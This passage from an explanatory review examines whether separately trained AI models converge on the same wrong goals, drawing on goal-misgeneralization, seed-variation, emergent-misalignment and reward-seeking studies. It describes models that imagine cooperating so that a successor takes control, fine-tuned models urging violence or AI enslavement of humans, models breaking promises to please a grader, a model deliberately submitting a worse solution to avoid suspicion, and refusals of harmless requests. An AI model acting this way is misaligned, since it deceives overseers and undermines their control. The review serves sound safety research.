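Adding agents shrinks the idiosyncratic part but does not change the systematic part. The table uses two of the groups from the exercise example. One has an average on target and a variance of 8, and the other has an average gap of 6 and a variance of 2.

| Average gap | Variance | 1 agent | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
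| 6 | 2 | 38 | 36.2 | 36.002 |

Cannell's stronger wording also works for goals with many dimensions. Let each agent's goal be an arrow, and score its alignment as 1 if it points exactly where people want and 0 if it is at right angles to that direction. (This score is the cosine of the angle between them.) Suppose each arrow has a part of length 0.1 in the desired direction and a part of length 1 in a random direction at right angles to it. One agent scores only

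0.1/√(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.10.

Averaging 10,000 such agents leaves the desired part at 0.1, but the random parts mostly cancel and shrink to about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average scores 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.01²), or about 0.995.

The cancellation fails if the agents share a wrong goal. If every arrow also had a part of length 0.3 in the same unwanted direction, the average of the 10,000 arrows would score only about 0.32, and adding more agents would not help.

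The agents also have to be independent. A million copies of three models count as three agents for this purpose, because copies of the same model make the same errors. If Hubinger is right about copying and fine-tuning, the number of independent agents may be very small even when AI systems are widely used.

The distribution of power among agents matters as much as their number. If 100 agents have equal influence, averaging leaves 1 percent of the variance. If one of them has 90 percent of the influence and the others share the rest equally, it leaves 81 percent. Cannell recognizes this limit and compares an AI system that suddenly took over the world to one medieval person who did so by magic. The goals of the rest of the population would no longer matter. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness, which he says still leaves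 a high risk of doom.

Some harms do not average out, even among equals. If 999 systems refuse to help make a dangerous virus and one agrees, the virus can still be made. Agents with different goals may also fight rather than compromise, and a war can leave everyone worse off than if any one of the agents had achieved its goals.

Human family size is also a poor example of departures from fitness cancelling out. No couple can exceed the most descendants it could have had, so one couple's shortfall can't offset another's. The human population is large mainly because of food, medicine and other technology, and its size doesn't show that individual departures balanced out.

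### Shared drives that divide agents

Even if every model had the same drive, they might want different outcomes. Most people want respect, and many conflicts arise because they want it for themselves. Two colleagues who both want to be head of department have the same ambition, but only one can get the job.

A self-regarding goal is about the agent's own state, such as "I have high status". Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because "I" refers to whoever says it. A goal such as "there are many forests" is about the world, so anyone who achieves it achieves it for everyone who shares it.

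A widely shared drive does not necessarily give people a common cause, because many such drives are self-regarding. One person's meal does not relieve another's hunger, for example. The human taste for sweets is systematic, but few people would give up dessert for life so that a stranger could have more. Some shared goals do unite people, as when two parents love the same child.

This affects whether a model would wait for its successor. In the earlier calculation, waiting made sense only if the model valued the successor's success highly enough compared with its own. If each model wanted to maximize its own reward, their goals would look identical to a researcher, but the present model would gain nothing from its successor's reward. It would have no more reason to wait than if the successor wanted something entirely different.

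Hubinger expects copies of a model to cooperate fairly well even if their goals are selfish. For instance, they could agree that a successor that wins control will load the saved weights of an earlier model that waited and give it the reward it wanted. The earlier model would have to trust the successor to keep the deal once the successor no longer needed its help. Models that reason alike might predict each other well enough for this, but people are also built alike and often fail to cooperate.

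Much depends on what a model counts as itself. People save for retirement because they regard the old person who will spend the money as themselves. A model might similarly regard a fine-tuned version, or any model with the same name, as itself. Training may never have distinguished these possibilities, because a goal about this copy's reward could lead to the same behaviour as a goal about every later version's reward until the model had a successor to consider.

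## Do repeated AI training runs produce the same wrong goal?

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors. Researchers have since trained real agents much like it, in one case hundreds of times with only the random seed changed. The evidence about large models is less direct, because leading language models are far too expensive to retrain just to see whether they turn out the same.

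*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why repeated runs could produce the same wrong goal or different ones. Two models can do equally well in training and still behave differently in new situations. Which model a run produces depends partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to find some solutions more readily than others, and partly on chance, such as the starting weights. Inductive biases are the same in every run of a given set-up, so they make the runs more likely to produce the same wrong goal, while chance makes the results more likely to differ.

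Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. For example, they showed the language model Gopher ten sums with two unknown numbers each, in which the computer asked the user for those numbers before answering. When then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" This fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but we don't have to suppose that Gopher wanted to ask questions. Most experiments on wrong goals identify them only by behaviour.

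### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

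An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), another team's agent got the coin in 59 percent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned a different wrong goal in each game, but the same one across runs with several random seeds. Agents trained in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In the game with too many keys, which Ngo and colleagues cite, some agents even tried to reach the pictures at the edge of the screen that showed keys they already had.

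Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal or gives more frequent guidance. An agent in CoinRun can make progress to the right at almost any moment, but it reaches the coin only once. This is true for any seed, which would explain why the runs produced the same wrong goal.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably in the test. Two developers with slightly different training data could therefore get models with different goals, even if each developer's own runs always produced the same goal.

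Researchers also needed an extra experiment to tell whether the CoinRun agents were trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. The researchers made the wall passable, and the agents went through and kept going in all 114 cases where they reached it. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

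### A thousand agents that differed only in seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this choice by training more than 1,000 agents. Using a smaller maze cut the computing time for each run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. Within each experiment, agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and training mazes. The researchers then tested each agent's choices in 1,000 new mazes.

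| Choice in the test | What 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |

Most of these agents still moved efficiently, so they differed in what they pursued rather than in ability. The first two rows show the same 100 agents, and a researcher who had tested them only with the red line would have concluded that nearly all of them pursued yellow things.

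The likely explanation is that a screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, and the agents received the red, green and blue parts of the picture separately. An agent could find a yellow line using only the red part or only the green part, and nothing in training favoured either. In a maze with a black background, a green line would be invisible to an agent that relied on red, but would look exactly as the yellow line had in training to one that relied on green.

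To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line, leaving much of it unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because shape took priority over colour in its choices.

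Most of the agents followed colour more than shape, but the colour that mattered differed from agent to agent. Whether the wrong goal was systematic therefore depends on how specifically one describes it, as with the desserts. If an unwanted goal recurs in one test, a developer can't assume that it will recur in the same form elsewhere.

Some differences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three parts of the picture, and gave them 11 different choices. One capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and none of the other 511 did. If one run in 500 has such a preference, someone who trains 20 agents has only about a 4 percent chance of seeing it:

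1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

It would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rare preference at least once. But the researchers searched thousands of measurements for oddities, so they were bound to find some. A rare preference between coloured shapes also doesn't show how often a large model would have a rare goal that mattered.

Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) trained simple agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environments drove how the agents' goals carried over. Agents that meet the same salient features should therefore tend to acquire similar wrong goals, though whether a feature is salient depends on how the agent perceives its surroundings, as the red and green lines show.

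### Retraining language models

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) is the best-known repetition of language-model training. It repeated the training of BERT, a small model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words, to produce 25 models that differ only in random seed. In one test, each model guessed whether a pronoun referred to, for example, a nurse or an engineer, and the test measured how closely these guesses followed the real proportions of women in those jobs. A score of 0 means that the guesses did not follow those proportions at all.

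The models had to learn the pronoun task first, so the researchers repeated that extra training five times for each model. The models' average scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the original seed had made no difference, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05. Individual models scored from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so someone who trained just one could have badly misjudged how biased such models usually are.

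All the same, the bias was in the same direction. If the ideal score is 0, the earlier formula for splitting a departure gives

0.45² + 0.11² ≈ 0.203 + 0.012 = 0.215,

and about 94 percent of the average squared gap is systematic. The models all learned from text with the same stereotypes in it, and the seed mainly changed how strongly those stereotypes affected their guesses.

The random seed also affects which stereotypes a model learns. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared runs profession by profession and found that their bias scores correlated at only about 0.60. Two models could therefore have the same overall bias but differ in how they stereotype a particular profession, such as plumbing. Neither study measured goals, since a model can associate nursing with women without pursuing any goal.

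Larger models may agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different random seeds disagreed about the next word. At first every model gave all words about the same probability, so the models agreed. Their predictions then converged sharply, diverged sharply, and slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. The models also agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words with more meaning.

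This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about all training runs by studying one. But training directly rewards predicting the next word, so we should expect runs to agree in those predictions. Wrong goals show up where training doesn't determine which choice a model makes, and models that agree about ordinary text could still choose differently there.

Some evidence on safety behaviour suggests that repeated training runs can produce models with different flaws. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that models from the same training recipe are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. It also cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which a new random seed for harmless fine-tuning changed how harmful a model's answers were overall.

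The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The jailbreak paper cites a finding by Larsen that chance in choosing words changes a model's decision to refuse on about a quarter of prompts. If a model from one training run refuses a request and a model from another complies, the two may still have the same tendencies, so researchers have to ask each model many times. Training two models with the same random seed also does not guarantee that they will be identical, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic can grow during training.

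Even fine-tuning is expensive enough to limit how often researchers repeat it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like reasoning errors in language models, repeated fine-tuning with three random seeds and notes that such comparisons are rare. With three runs, researchers can check whether an error usually has the same direction, but they will probably miss anything that happens in one run out of twenty.

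A training run that fails for technical reasons can also look as if it has learned a different goal. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Six of eight runs learned to earn high rewards. In one game, the two failing runs scored what players would get if they always refused to cooperate. Their scores are poor evidence that chance had produced two selfish models, because these runs had developed a mismatch in the probabilities used for training. Their language deteriorated, and they often stopped following the required answer format.

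### Repeated attempts by one model

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to split the errors of large models into bias and variance. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Bias measured how far a model's typical answer was from the right one, and variance measured how much its answers changed between attempts. They called the share of total error due to variance "incoherence".

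The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Separately, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. With increasing size, the models improved much faster at moving toward the right point than at reaching it reliably.

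These results mostly compare repeated attempts by one model, so they don't show whether separately trained models would make the same error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and model A always answers 13 while model B always answers 7. Each has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0 and its error looks entirely systematic. But the average answer across the two models is 10, so the error is entirely specific to each model. Now suppose both models answer 13 half the time and 7 half the time. Their incoherence is 1, the highest possible, although the models are exactly alike.

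The study is still relevant to wrong goals, because a model that fails differently on every attempt is not competently pursuing one wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. But their method needs tasks with a known right answer, such as answering a multiple-choice question or writing a program that passes certain tests, so it provides little evidence about open-ended goals and none about a goal that a model hides.

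### The same bad behaviour in different companies' models

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

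The rate rose to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The effect also appeared, though much less often, in a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Betley and colleagues trained the Qwen model five times, with a different random seed each time. On average, its misaligned answers increased as training on insecure code continued, but they did not in matching runs on secure code. This is one of the few times researchers have repeated the training of a fairly large model and looked for misalignment.

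Different training examples can have similar effects. Other researchers produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 percent. But the broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. A model that learns to give harmful answers to unsuspecting users may become more like a malicious character in general.

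The effect also appeared in a version of the Qwen model that had been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. So it does not depend on one company's method of training assistants. It may come from the human writing that all these models learned from, in which villains tend to be bad in several ways at once.

This evidence of similarity is limited because the researchers gave models from different developers the same harmful examples. They did not show that the developers' ordinary training would lead to the same problem. They also describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". A model that praises Nazis in one conversation and gives dangerous advice in another may not be pursuing any particular goal. Even GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

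### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what a model does, and the model might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same way as one that pursues the developers' aims, so the developers can't tell the two apart by watching their ordinary behaviour.

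In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders want by changing what models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used training to instill the beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognize a test.

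They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader on coding style also grew during training across 14 sets of programming tasks. The models' choices changed comparatively little from stage to stage when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and developers.

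This is better evidence about goals than most behavioural tests provide, because the researchers changed one belief and saw the behaviour change with it. It still doesn't show why a model follows the grader. One model may value approval for its own sake, while another seeks it only so that developers will leave its real goal alone, and both would behave the same way in this test.

The study also compared early and late versions of o3 from only one training run, so it can't show whether a second run would have developed the same tendency. Another company's models show hints of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a Claude Mythos model with access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion.

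In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had less of this training than o3, or a narrower kind. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every model trained this way comes to follow its grader.

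Training can strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's wishes even without a new goal in the reward. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests of its code. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. Two companies that accidentally reward cheating might therefore get models that share this tendency.

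### Why varied training might make models more alike

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what will earn reward.

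The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run makes 200 updates, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own trick for earning reward, and only the updates made there strengthen that trick. Thinking about the grader works everywhere, so every update strengthens it. Each update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1, and thinking about the grader starts with a millionth of the weight of each trick. With N environments, its final weight relative to one of the tricks is

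0.000001 × 1.1^(200 − 200/N).

| Number of environments | Final weight of thinking about the grader, relative to a trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 28 |

With a single environment, thinking about the grader does not become more common relative to the trick, and it stays extremely rare. With four environments, it becomes the more common strategy. The example assumes that both strategies earn equal reward and that a trick never helps outside its own environment. Both assumptions favour thinking about the grader. Many habits that have nothing to do with graders, such as checking one's work, are also useful across real tasks.

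If the prediction is right, leading developers could produce models with the same wrong goal without copying one another, because they all train on many kinds of tasks. Variety had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where changing the coin's position a little made agents pursue the coin. Agents that pursued a proxy lost reward when the coin moved, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants still earns full reward however many tasks its developers add.

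Experiments support the mathematics of how traits spread more than they support the prediction that models will converge. Apollo Research tested its framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that the Price equation closely tracked trait changes in real language models during reinforcement learning, as it had for a very simple agent. But a trait that correlates with reward in one company's training may not do so in another's.

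### Where leading models differ

Models from different companies often disagree when two good principles conflict. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural areas less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured the lower prices for reasons of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

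The researchers scored the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 cases. In more than 70,000, the models diverged much more, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Claude models also refused questionable requests up to seven times as often as the others. On other values, such as social equity, models from the same company did not consistently resemble each other. Nearly all the differences were limited, however, and every model refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming.

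The researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement, so the 70,000 cases, almost a quarter of the total, don't show how often models disagree on what people ordinarily ask. They drew the values from conversations with Claude and mostly used Claude models to judge the answers, which could also have affected the results. Many of the requests had no correct answer, so two models could differ without either having a wrong goal.

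The comparison also can't show what caused the differences, because the 12 models differ in their training text, rewards, size and written guidelines as well as their seeds. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's guidelines were often contradictory or vague in the cases where models disagreed most. That fits the colour experiment, where agents made different choices about something their training had left open.

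Unwanted behaviour can also differ between models from the same company. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests, and that later Claude models did so much less often. Without a second training run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same data and rewards, it is hard to tell whether the random seed contributed to these refusals.
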